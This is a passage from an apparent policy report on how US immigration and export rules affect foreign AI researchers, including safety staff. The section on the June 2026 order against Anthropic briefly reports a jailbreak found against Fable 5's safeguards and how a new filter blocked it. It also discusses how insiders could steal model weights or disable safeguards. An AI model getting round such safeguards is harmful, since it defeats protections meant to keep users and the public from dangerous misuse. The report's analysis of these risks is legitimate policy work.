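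Most of these workers were low-paid, many of them in construction, and they were tied to their employers much more strictly than H-1B workers are, so American reform would probably have a smaller effect on pay. The finding about departures may carry over better, since a researcher who is unhappy at one lab and cannot easily join another may decide to go home.

### The memo on applying from inside the country

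Until 2026, workers who reached the front of the queue usually applied through adjustment of status and kept working while they waited for a decision. In a memo issued on 21 May 2026, *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace*, USCIS described adjustment of status as extraordinary relief from the normal process of applying at a consulate abroad.

The law had always let officers refuse an applicant who met every requirement, but USCIS had routinely approved such applications, according to Morgan Lewis' *USCIS Issues New Policy Memorandum on Adjustment of Status* (2026). Under a new policy, officers are supposed to count applying from inside the country against applicants who could have used a consulate, according to Hindustan Times' *US green card rules lawsuit* (2026). Applicants may need "unusual or even outstanding equities", meaning personal circumstances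 strong enough to outweigh this, and the policy covers applications that were already pending (National Law Review's *New USCIS Policy on Adjustment of Status Applications* (2026)).

USCIS at first presented the change as close to a ban. Its spokesperson, Zach Kahler, said people in the country temporarily would have to apply from their home countries "except in extraordinary circumstances". About a week later, DHS said the memo merely restated existing law (Samson, 2026, *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom*). A spokesperson had also said that people whose work brought an "economic benefit" or served the national interest could probably stay and apply. Companies had been lobbying hard in private, and the technology industry had taken its concerns to the White House (Samson, 2026, *Business lobbying, court ruling rattle Trump’s green card crackdown*).

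A frontier lab could make a good case that its researchers bring an economic benefit. But a spokesperson's remark does not bind the officer who decides an application. Lawyers writing after the partial retreat also found no clear guidance on how USCIS would apply the memo (Brooks, LaMorticella and colleagues, *USCIS Policy Memorandum Impacting Adjustment of Status Applications*).

In the memo, USCIS acknowledged that H-1B and L-1 holders may lawfully plan to settle while on a temporary visa, a principle known as dual intent. Even they are not guaranteed approval, according to National Law Review's *New USCIS Policy Memorandum Addresses Adjustment of Status Adjudications*. O-1 holders have commonly become permanent residents by the same route, according to Mondaq's *Adjustment Of Status Is Not An “Extraordinary” Benefit* (2026), but their position is weaker because USCIS did not give the O-1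 as an example of a dual-intent visa. Separate regulations let people hold an O-1 while seeking a green card, so officers have no obvious reason to treat them worse. If some do, frontier labs would be affected more than most employers, because they probably rely heavily on the O-1.

Going abroad to apply for a green card also carries a risk. Zifan Wang, the Meta researcher who moved to London after a family visit to China, had an O-1 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. Häzaq's account placed the refusal at San Francisco. Wang wrote in a post, reproduced in NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*, that he had been denied a new O-1 visa stamp, which he needed to re-enter the United States. He had permission to work in the country but could not return. Wang was not applying for a green card, but someone who leaves for a consular interview faces a similar risk if the consulate delays or refuses.

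Applying at a consulate was not an alternative for people from 75 countries, including Iran, Russia and Pakistan but not India or China, because the State Department had stopped issuing them immigrant visas. A federal judge struck down that policy in August 2026, according to *Judge Blocks Immigrant Visa Suspension Affecting 75 Countries* (Maurer, 2026).

University faculty groups, unions and six applicants sued over the memo on 5 October 2026 in a federal court in Massachusetts. Their case, *American Association of University Professors v. Mullin*, also challenges an August policy that lets officers deny some applications without first asking for missing evidence. If the filing problem that Brown suspected in Chen's case had arisen under that policy, Chen might have had no chance to correct it. According to the complaint, USCIS denied one plaintiff's application in September even though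 it had found her eligible. The government calls the suit frivolous. Filing the suit did not suspend either policy, as Mundo Now's *Lawsuit Challenges USCIS Green Card Policies* (2026) points out.

The memo may already have tied workers more closely to their employers, whatever the court decides. While a final green card application is pending, the applicant can hold a work permit that does not depend on any employer, and many people have let their H-1B lapse and relied on that permit. If USCIS then refuses the application, they lose the right to work at once. A cautious worker will now keep their H-1B or O-1 until the green card arrives, and will need an employer's continued support to do so.

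### Companies shut out of PERM

On 8 October 2026, Vice President JD Vance and the labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, announced that the government would stop processing PERM applications from eight employers: Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCL and Capgemini. No frontier lab was on the list, though Microsoft trains its own AI models and employs many AI researchers.

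Vance accused Microsoft of laying off Americans and replacing them with "foreign indentured servants" but gave no evidence, according to News India Times' *Trump Officials Block Microsoft's Access To Program For Employee Green Cards* (2026). Microsoft replied that it mostly used H-1Bs for people who already worked there and that its wages were among the highest of any H-1B employer. Vance's phrase captures fairly well how critics see the visa's tie to an employer. But suspending Microsoft's access to the green card program leaves that tie in place and blocks the usual way out of it.

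The government has not named a legal basis for the suspension. According to Legal 500, the most likely one is a regulation that allows suspensions of up to 180 days in cases of possible fraud, or longer while an investigation continues. Reports of the announcement mentioned active investigations at only two of the eight companies. The government apparently chose the other six because they file so many applications, and the regulation does not obviously allow a suspension for that reason.

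The suspension does not affect anyone's current H-1B, so its consequences depend on how far each worker had got in the green card process. Someone with an approved petition keeps the priority date, unless an investigation leads USCIS to revoke the petition. Someone with a pending application has to wait, but should still be able to extend an H-1B a year at a time once 365 days have passed since filing. People nearing the six-year H-1B limit are in the worst position if the company never filed for them. They have to find another employer, qualify for a route that doesn't require PERM, or leave the country.

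Microsoft was already starting very few green card applications, which left many of its workers with almost no route to a green card through the company. It filed only 23 PERM applications in the 11 months after its 2025 layoffs, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft filed just 23 employment-based green card applications in 11 months* (2026). The government approved about 3,700 H-1B petitions for Microsoft in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. These figures cover different periods, and many H-1B workers already had green card applications under way.

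According to Legal 500, the suspension reverses the usual effect of sponsorship. Staying with a sponsor normally brings a green card closer, but at a company affected by the suspension it may delay one indefinitely. Foreign employees therefore have a reason to look for work elsewhere, including at the labs competing with Microsoft for researchers.

### OpenAI's advertisements

In August 2026 OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $1.2 million, and to set aside up to $2 million in back pay, to settle allegations that they had discriminated against American applicants in PERM recruitment. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left PERM jobs off its careers website, required paper applications and advertised some positions on late-night radio. The department's *Settlement Agreement*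 covers five OpenAI advertisements between June 2023 and April 2025 and one by Statsig. OpenAI denies the allegations.

The case involved fewer than ten positions, which is very few for a company with 63 certified H-1B applications in one quarter, though OpenAI may have filed other PERM applications that the department did not question. Its researchers probably get green cards mainly through EB-1 and the national interest waiver.

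The settlement terms also help explain why companies hide such advertisements. PERM tests whether any American meets the job's minimum requirements, whereas a lab looks for the best person it can find. Under the agreement, OpenAI has to report American applicants who met the PERM standard even if they would have failed its ordinary hiring standard. A job on OpenAI's website attracts a great many applicants, and at least one will usually meet the minimum, which makes the PERM application fail. The government argues that the law intends this result. Employers can reply that the foreign worker already holds the job, so an American who applies is competing for a vacancy that does not exist.

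Other companies have faced similar allegations. The government alleged that Cloudera, a data software company, told job applicants to write to an email address that could not receive outside messages. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that Cloudera settled in October and cannot use PERM for two years.

### The November proposal

On 17 November 2026 the Department of Labor proposed to rewrite the PERM rules. Employers would have to advertise for at least 90 days in the same way as they do for other jobs, including on their careers websites, and submit the résumés of all American applicants. If an employer used a method less accessible than its normal hiring, the department would presume bad faith and refer the matter to the Justice Department, according to Dickinson Wright's *Proposed PERM Overhaul* (2026). The proposal would also abolish an exemption from the labour-market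 test for people of exceptional ability in the sciences. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and the current rules apply until the department issues a final rule.

The proposed rule on layoffs could matter most to large technology companies. It would bar an employer that had laid off American workers from filing for jobs in the same or a similar occupation and area for two years. Employers can currently file after a layoff, but if it happened in the previous six months, they must notify the workers they laid off and consider them for the job, as National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Major Changes to the PERM Labor Certification Process* explains.

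A two-year wait to file after a layoff takes up a third of a six-year H-1B. To extend the visa a year at a time beyond the sixth year, a worker needs an application filed by the end of the fifth, so that 365 days have passed when the sixth ends. Suppose a company lays off some of its engineers when a foreign colleague has been on an H-1B for three years and one month. The company could not file for that colleague until five years and one month, too late to extend the visa without a break. Another layoff in the meantime would restart the two years. The colleague could move to an employer with no recent layoffs, and a lab that is still growing would be an obvious choice, but the lab would have to begin PERM almost immediately.

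## Safety researchers: nonprofits, short fellowships and the cost of losing a job

A large AI company can offer a foreign researcher immigration lawyers and a choice of visa routes, but many safety researchers work for small nonprofits that have sponsored only a few people, or hold fellowships that last a few months. Their careers also fit the visa system less well. Papers, prizes and high pay help an O-1 application, and higher pay now also improves the odds in the H-1B lottery. But much safety research appears on blogs and forums instead of in journals, the field has few established prizes, and nonprofits pay less than frontier labs.

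The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, filed three H-1B labour condition applications in 2023 and two in 2025, at a median salary of $120,000, according to Ellis' *Center for AI Safety*, which compiles Labor Department records. By comparison, Anthropic had 59 certified in a single quarter, and the average AI worker in EIG's H-1B data earned $150,000. Ellis lists no PERM applications by the Center, though its staff could seek green cards through routes that don't require PERM.

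### When a nonprofit can skip the H-1B draw

Universities are automatically exempt from the annual cap, but a safety nonprofit has to show that it is both tax-exempt and a research organisation. Until January 2025 it had to be "primarily engaged" in research. Now research need only be one of its fundamental activities, according to CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel officers. A group that tests models and also runs public campaigns therefore has a better case for exemption than it did before.

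Groups that work only on AI policy may still struggle to qualify for the H-1B cap exemption. The law firm Immi-USA's guide, *H-1B Cap Exempt Employers, Processing Times, Eligibility, Transfers*, lists policy nonprofits among those that do not qualify. The regulation contains no such exclusion, so a group's eligibility would probably depend on whether USCIS accepted its policy work as research.

A nonprofit must prove that it qualifies for the cap exemption, and if it fails, it may be too late to seek an ordinary H-1B place. MeritDraft reproduces an appeal decision in which an organisation claimed the exemption under the older test after that year's cap season had closed. When it lost the appeal, it had no ordinary H-1B place to fall back on.

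Some of the best-known safety employers seem to have used the exemption. In comments on a post by Andy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many safety researchers discuss their work, one user wrote that several people had joined OpenAI this way when it was a charity, and believed that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, was using it too. Both claims rest on the user's recollection rather than visa records. Another commenter warned that an organisation sponsoring its first exempt worker should expect delays while its lawyers argue with USCIS about whether it qualifies.

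An employer that doesn't qualify for the exemption can sometimes sponsor a worker who does. A worker counts as exempt if they spend at least half their working time on duties at a qualifying institution, and remote work within the United States can count, according to the law firm Duane Morris. A policy nonprofit could therefore sponsor someone who spends three days a week on a university research project.

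DHS plans to narrow these exemptions. Chadha reports in *H-1B shake-up* that a proposal to revise them reached the White House for review on 24 August 2026, but the government had not yet said which organisations would lose their exemption. A small nonprofit that lost its exemption would have to enter the draw and, if DHS adopts the proposed $103,265 fee, pay it for each new worker.

### The O-1 for safety researchers

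The O-1 is not subject to the cap or the fee. Applicants without a major international award must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include prizes, scholarly articles, judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. USCIS then considers whether the evidence as a whole shows that the person is at the top of their field.

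A researcher who publishes at leading conferences, reviews for them and has developed a widely used test could meet three criteria on a nonprofit salary. Someone whose best work is a confidential evaluation of an unreleased model would find this harder, because they may not be allowed to describe the work. Recent graduates and people who have just moved into safety from another field have the weakest cases, and fellowships recruit many people from both groups.

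### Fellowships of a few months

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a fellowship that pairs people entering the field with experienced safety researchers. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, its winter 2027 programme runs from 19 January to 10 April in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive $19,200, plus housing and travel. MATS provides J-1 visas for non-Americans who come to Berkeley. Fellows on these visas must attend full-time, although other strong candidates can sometimes take part for 20 hours a week.

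An earlier version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* advised fellows to enter the United States as visitors, using either a B-1 business visa, which allows up to 180 days, or the visa waiver for citizens of certain countries, which allows up to 90. A 12-week programme fits within 90 days, but the four-to-six-month extension that followed did not. London was the default location for extensions at the time.

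Visitor status also limits what a fellow can do. According to MIT ISchO's *B-1 Business Visa and WB Visa Waiver for Business*, business visitors may not accept research positions or other employment. MATS describes its stipends as private grants for independent research, which is different from a job, but a border officer might not agree. The J-1 suits a fellowship better because research exchanges are one of its purposes.

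Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. The requirement applies mainly to people with government funding, or with skills on a State Department list for their country. The department removed China and India from the list in December 2024, so the requirement should not normally affect Chinese and Indian citizens on privately funded fellowships.

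Fellows who cannot get an American visa can probably work from the London office, but MATS offers no visa support there. The London option therefore helps a British or Irish citizen more than an Indian citizen who would need permission to work in Britain too. MATS also allows remote participation case by case, mostly depending on the mentor. A remote fellow can do the research without an American visa but misses the daily contact with other researchers that MATS calls a core part of the programme. Fellows can also work remotely during the extension, which now lasts 6 or 12 months. About 80 per cent of those who apply for the extension are accepted.

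The H-1B calendar makes it hard for a lab to hire a fellow straight after the programme. If a lab decides in May 2027 to hire someone whose fellowship has just ended, it has missed that year's March draw. It has to register the fellow in March 2028 and, if selected, the fellow can start that October, almost eighteen months after the fellowship ended. For an October 2027 start, the lab would have had to register the fellow during the fellowship. A cap-exempt nonprofit could file a petition in May 2027. The extension can fill part of the gap, and a fellow with a strong enough record could try for an O-1.

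### From a nonprofit to a frontier lab

A researcher on a cap-exempt H-1B who is offered a job at a company needs a place under the cap to take it. If the year's places have run out, they cannot move until the next fiscal year begins in October, as the legal publisher Nolo explains.

A company can avoid the H-1B lottery by filing a second, cap-exempt petition for a researcher who also works part-time for an exempt employer, according to ImLaw's *H-1B Cap-Exempt Employers and Individuals*. Mintz's *DHS Codifies and Clarifies the Parameters of Cap-Exempt H-1B Employment* (2016) notes that USCIS may revoke the company's petition if the exempt job ends. A lab might accept this arrangement for someone with a part-time university post. It would have more reason to refuse if the other employer tested the lab's models, because the researcher could have a conflict of interest.

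Moving from a lab to a nonprofit is much easier. A nonprofit can hire a researcher from a lab at any time, and a researcher already counted against the cap can usually return to a company without entering the lottery again. A foreign researcher who wants to work in both places therefore does better to start at a lab. The difficulty of leaving a nonprofit for a lab gives nonprofits some protection from competitors that pay far more, but it hurts foreign staff who would have liked to leave.

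### What the field says about its losses

There is very little evidence on how many safety researchers the United States has lost over visas. One forum user wrote that visa problems had driven many people they considered particularly impactful out of Berkeley. The user gave no names, numbers or dates, and was arguing that safety research benefits from immigration. The claim is plausible, since Berkeley has many short fellowships and small nonprofits, but an anecdote cannot show whether safety research loses a larger share of its people than the rest of AI does. CSET's surveys of AI researchers and graduates do not report results for safety staff separately.

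Some people in the field seem to lack legal help, since a volunteer advice service, High Impact Aliens, exists mainly for those who cannot afford a lawyer. Its founder, who posts as tzukitchan and is not a lawyer, offers 30-minute calls about ways to work in the United States and runs a group chat for people who have been through the process. A researcher at Google would probably take the same questions to the company's lawyers. Forum users have also suggested that one organisation could handle visas for many small safety groups, so that each group would not have to learn the system when it hires its first foreign employee.

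### Losing a job, now and under the proposed rule

Before the 60-day grace period took effect in January 2017, workers were generally out of status the day after their job ended, and the September 2026 proposal would restore that rule, according to Manifest Law (2026). The grace period covers people who resign as well as those who are dismissed, and a worker can use it once during each approved petition (Fragomen, *United States*, 2026). It begins the day after the last day of pay, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*.

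USCIS can shorten or refuse the 60-day grace period, and Fragomen reports that refusals have recently become more common. The agency decides only when it rules on the worker's next application, and by then an H-1B worker may already have started a new job.

Suppose a frontier lab dismisses a safety researcher whose last paid day is 1 March 2027 and whose visa has two years left. Under the current rule, a new employer has from 2 March to 30 April to file for her. If she holds an H-1B that counted against the cap, any employer can do so. Before the employer files, the Labor Department can take seven working days to certify the employer's application, so an offer in the last week of April would probably come too late.

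If she holds an O-1, USCIS must also receive the new petition by 30 April. She can then stay while USCIS considers it, even beyond the 60 days (USCIS, *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment*, 2025), but she cannot work until it is approved.

Under the proposed rule, she would be out of status on 2 March. To keep working in the country, she would need a new employer to file a petition before her job ended, perhaps before she knew she was losing it. Otherwise she would have to leave, wait for approval of a new employer's petition, get a new visa if she could no longer use the old one, and return.

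In its objection to the rule, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce says a worker could also apply immediately for visitor status. But USCIS would not rule on a new employer's petition until it had approved that application, and the worker would have no right to work in the meantime.

| Permission | Current rule | Proposed rule |
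|---|---|---|
| H-1B that counted against the cap | Up to 60 days for any employer to file; work can start when USCIS receives the petition | Out of status the next day; a new employer must file before the job ends |
| H-1B through an exempt nonprofit | Up to 60 days, but usually only another exempt employer can hire the worker without a draw | Out of status the next day, with the same limited choice of employers |
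| O-1 | Up to 60 days for a new employer to file; work starts only after approval | Out of status the next day; a new employer must file before the job ends |
| J-1 fellowship | Separate J-1 rules | No change |

Advance notice would matter much more under the proposed rule. Two months' notice would give a researcher time to find another sponsor while still employed. But a lab that distrusts someone may want to cut off their access at once, and Manifest Law notes that DHS has not said when employment ends for people who are paid but not working, such as those on severance pay or garden leave.

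DHS argues that permission to stay should depend on the job that justified it. It also wants to avoid checking whether each person qualifies for the grace period, a question it says may have come up in more than 1.9 million filings since October 2017. Shen replies that this figure counts filings that might have needed a first check, and that DHS has not estimated how much time it would save. DHS assumes that companies would either offer the jobs to equally qualified Americans or petition for the foreign workers again, according to Prothom Alo's *Trump administration proposes ending 60-day H-1B visa grace period after job loss*.

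DHS had not issued a final rule as of 25 November 2026, according to a company announcement in The Signal (2026). The rule that created the grace period took effect about twelve and a half months after it was proposed, Manifest Law notes. At that pace, the grace period would end in late September 2027, unless DHS changed its plans or a court intervened.

### Visa dependence and dissent

Safety staff sometimes have to tell their employer that a valuable product is too dangerous to release. Anyone who does so may worry about their pay, shares and references. A visa holder who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country, and so may their spouse and children. Critics therefore argue that tying visas to an employer discourages foreign staff from objecting, resigning or reporting misconduct.

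A researcher's risk of losing the right to stay by objecting is the chance of being dismissed for it multiplied by the chance of then failing to find a new sponsor in time. If the chance of dismissal is 5 per cent and the chance of not finding a sponsor is 20 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent. If abolishing the grace period raised the second figure to 80 per cent, the risk would be 4 per cent.

These numbers are only illustrative. Someone who resigns without another job faces the full risk, s, which the proposed rule would raise from 20 to 80 per cent. The rule would therefore put more pressure on people who want to resign in protest than on people who raise a concern at work. Researchers could reduce the risk by finding a new employer first, but they might then have to stay for weeks at a company whose conduct they consider dangerous.

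Well-known researchers can probably find a new sponsor within 60 days. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, which shows how quickly such a researcher can be hired, whatever his own immigration status. Junior researchers and AI policy specialists have fewer possible employers, and people on exempt H-1Bs have fewer still.

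Hunt and Xie found that skilled visa holders change jobs about as often as similar Americans, which suggests that many can find new sponsors. But most people who change jobs choose when to go and leave on reasonable terms. Another lab might hesitate to hire someone who had publicly accused their last employer of recklessness.

Research on workplace complaints gives the argument some support. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson studied Secure Communities, a programme under which local police shared fingerprints with immigration authorities. Complaints to government safety regulators fell at workplaces with Hispanic workers, while injuries rose. Fear of immigration enforcement can evidently keep people from reporting physical danger. But many of the workers with most to fear had no legal status, so the effect on a researcher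 with a visa and several job offers would probably be smaller. Neither this study nor Hunt and Xie's covers AI labs, so neither measures how much visas discourage dissent there.

Citizens have reasons to keep quiet too. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, and their immigration status is unknown. The letter, which was not mainly about visas, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated.

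California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger of catastrophe. The law covers foreign employees as well as Americans, and it may make dismissal less likely by making it more costly for the lab. But a state law cannot extend a federal visa, so a researcher could win a retaliation case after having to leave the country.

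Federal law bars employers from punishing H-1B workers for reporting breaches of the labour condition application, such as underpayment, and USCIS can excuse a loss of status that results from such retaliation. These protections would not normally cover a worker who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon.

Some researchers could instead apply for a work permit on grounds of "compelling circumstances", which can include retaliation by an employer. Applicants must have an approved green card petition and still be in the queue for a green card, so the permit mostly helps people from India and China. Dismissed workers can currently apply during the grace period. If DHS abolishes the grace period, they would have to apply before their job ends.

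## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States, so even researchers with valid visas and secure jobs lost the right to work with those models.

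### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend software against attack.

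The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, a person close to the company said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before providing its two strongest models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone and kept its older models available.

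Lutnick's letter did not explain what prompted the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

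Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one flaw, as could every other model Anthropic tried. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

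There were other explanations for the order. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributed it to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that some observers suspected a political motive, because President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. None of these accounts alleged misconduct by a foreign employee. Anthropic's foreign staff may have lost access only because the order covered every foreign person.

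Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff were allowed to use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one designed for the public. On 30 June, the department lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

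In return, Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power to help them. The settlement covered only these two models, so the department could try to restrict a later model from any lab in the same way.

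### How using a model can count as an export

The order relied on the idea of a deemed export. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A company that would need a licence to send a controlled chip design to India, for example, also needs one to share the design with an Indian engineer in its California office.

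The export rules go by a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, not the country of birth used for green card queues. They would therefore have treated Ketan Khare as Indian during his years on an H-1B, although he was born in Kuwait.

Whether a company needs an export licence usually depends on the technology and the country. But the Commerce Department can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

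It is doubtful whether letting someone use a model "releases" any technology. Users see the model's answers but not its source code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not in itself an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department lacked that power.

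The government could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review considers the argument weak because the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

The case is stronger for employees who work with the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so giving an employee the weights probably does count as releasing technology. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for some of Anthropic's researchers and weakest for its customers.

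The order went further than the rule it cited, which concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying that rule to every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but now that the controls are gone, the courts may never decide whether the rule can be used this way. The head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

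### Who counted as foreign

Anthropic and most news reports said the order applied to "foreign nationals", and Kahn wrote of "non-citizen employees". Either phrase would include green card holders. But the licence requirement in Lutnick's letter applied to any "foreign person", which the export rules define more narrowly. The term excludes "US persons", who include US citizens, green card holders, and people with refugee status or asylum. Researchers on an H-1B, an O-1, OPT or any other temporary permission are normally foreign persons, however long they have lived in the country.

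The order seems to have used this ordinary definition. Harvard Law Review reads it that way, and Rozenshtein describes the affected staff as neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some doubt remains because Lutnick's second letter referred to "foreign national employees" instead. A cautious company might have blocked green card holders too, to avoid the risk of prosecution.

Under the ordinary definition, a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept access while a British colleague on an O-1 lost it. That is a strange result if the aim was to keep the models from Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Exempting green card holders also gives researchers another reason to want a green card, and it leaves Indian and Chinese applicants exposed to such orders the longest because they wait longest for one.

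### Keeping the job but losing the work

Between 11 and 13 June, the order took away some foreign workers' legal right to use the models they were employed to build or test. Nearly a week later, many employees still had little idea why, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?"*, which drew on New York Times reporting. The order did not cancel anyone's visa or end anyone's job, so a count of Anthropic's foreign staff, or of foreign researchers in the United States, would have been the same on both dates.

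Safety work was especially vulnerable to the order because much of it requires direct access to the newest model. The table shows how the order's terms applied to a foreign employee without a licence between 12 and 26 June.

| Safety task | Access it needs | Allowed under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Asking the model questions, often with safeguards off | No |
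| Looking for jailbreaks | Asking the model questions with safeguards on | No |
| Building filters that block dangerous requests | Some design work needs no access; final checks need the model | Only in part |
| Studying how the model works internally | The weights | No |
| Designing future tests, or testing older models | No access to the new models | Yes |

A foreign employee could probably still read a colleague's test results, because the letter restricted the models and did not mention individual outputs. But a safety tester often has to see the model's answer before deciding what to ask next, so someone working only from colleagues' results would be much slower.

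Rozenshtein warned that restricting the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It has not published how many were foreign persons. The company still trained and tested its new filter before the end of June, so the order did not stop the fix, though it may have slowed it. It also seems unclear from published accounts whether American employees could keep using the models internally after the public shutdown.

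Losing access for two weeks is a nuisance, but losing it for a year could leave a researcher unable to contribute to their team. The employer could apply for a licence for each person or move them to other work. Because an O-1 covers only the job described in the petition, restricted access could eventually cause visa problems too.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. The controls ended too soon to test his prediction well, and there seem to be no published reports of a researcher leaving because of them.

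### Proposals to exclude or vet foreign staff

The companies had expected a restriction of this kind. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that, in the days before the order, the industry was working to ensure that foreign researchers could keep developing the most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, summarising an account in the technology news site The Information, says that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, that companies objected, and that the idea did not appear in Trump's executive order on AI of 2 June.

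The security argument does not depend on the Fable jailbreak. Models inside a lab are usually more capable and less restricted than the public versions. An employee with enough access could steal the weights, disable safeguards or get the model to produce export-controlled information. A foreign government may also find it easier to pressure someone whose family lives in its territory. Chipmakers and defence contractors have restricted foreign employees' access to sensitive technology for decades, and it is hard to see why AI labs should be exempt if their models are as dangerous as the labs say.

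The main reply is that the labs depend on foreigners. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that applying the June rule to every lab could make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many of their developers are foreign. That goes too far, since the government could grant licences, as it in effect did for Anthropic's staff on 26 June. Just Security notes that most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, but a rule on foreign persons would not affect those who are now citizens or green card holders. Even so, losing a minority of a research team could do serious damage, and some of those excluded would probably go to competitors abroad.

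Just Security recommends vetting employees according to how much harm they could do. For most staff, a lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests for cyber or weapons risks would also answer questions about their travel, finances and contacts abroad. The few who could copy the weights or turn off safeguards would undergo vetting closer to that for a security clearance. This would match the risk better than the June order, which treated Canadians and Russians alike. Labs would have good reason to vet Americans in the most sensitive jobs too, since citizens can also steal weights.

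Safety staff would bear more of this burden than most employees, because their work involves unreleased models and dangerous capabilities. Vetting might not be enough for Chinese citizens, because the rules on military technology, which are separate from the Commerce Department's, include a policy of refusing licences for them. A lab might therefore have to keep Chinese staff out of some tests for weapons risks, even if it trusted them. Where a licence is possible, each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

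About a week before the order to Anthropic, a national security memorandum directed defence and intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies and listed help with vetting staff as one option. Such help could solve a problem with California law, which gives employees the right to request a copy of some background reports. A company may not want an employee to see its suspicions about foreign spies, but the government could withhold that information and give the company only a recommendation.

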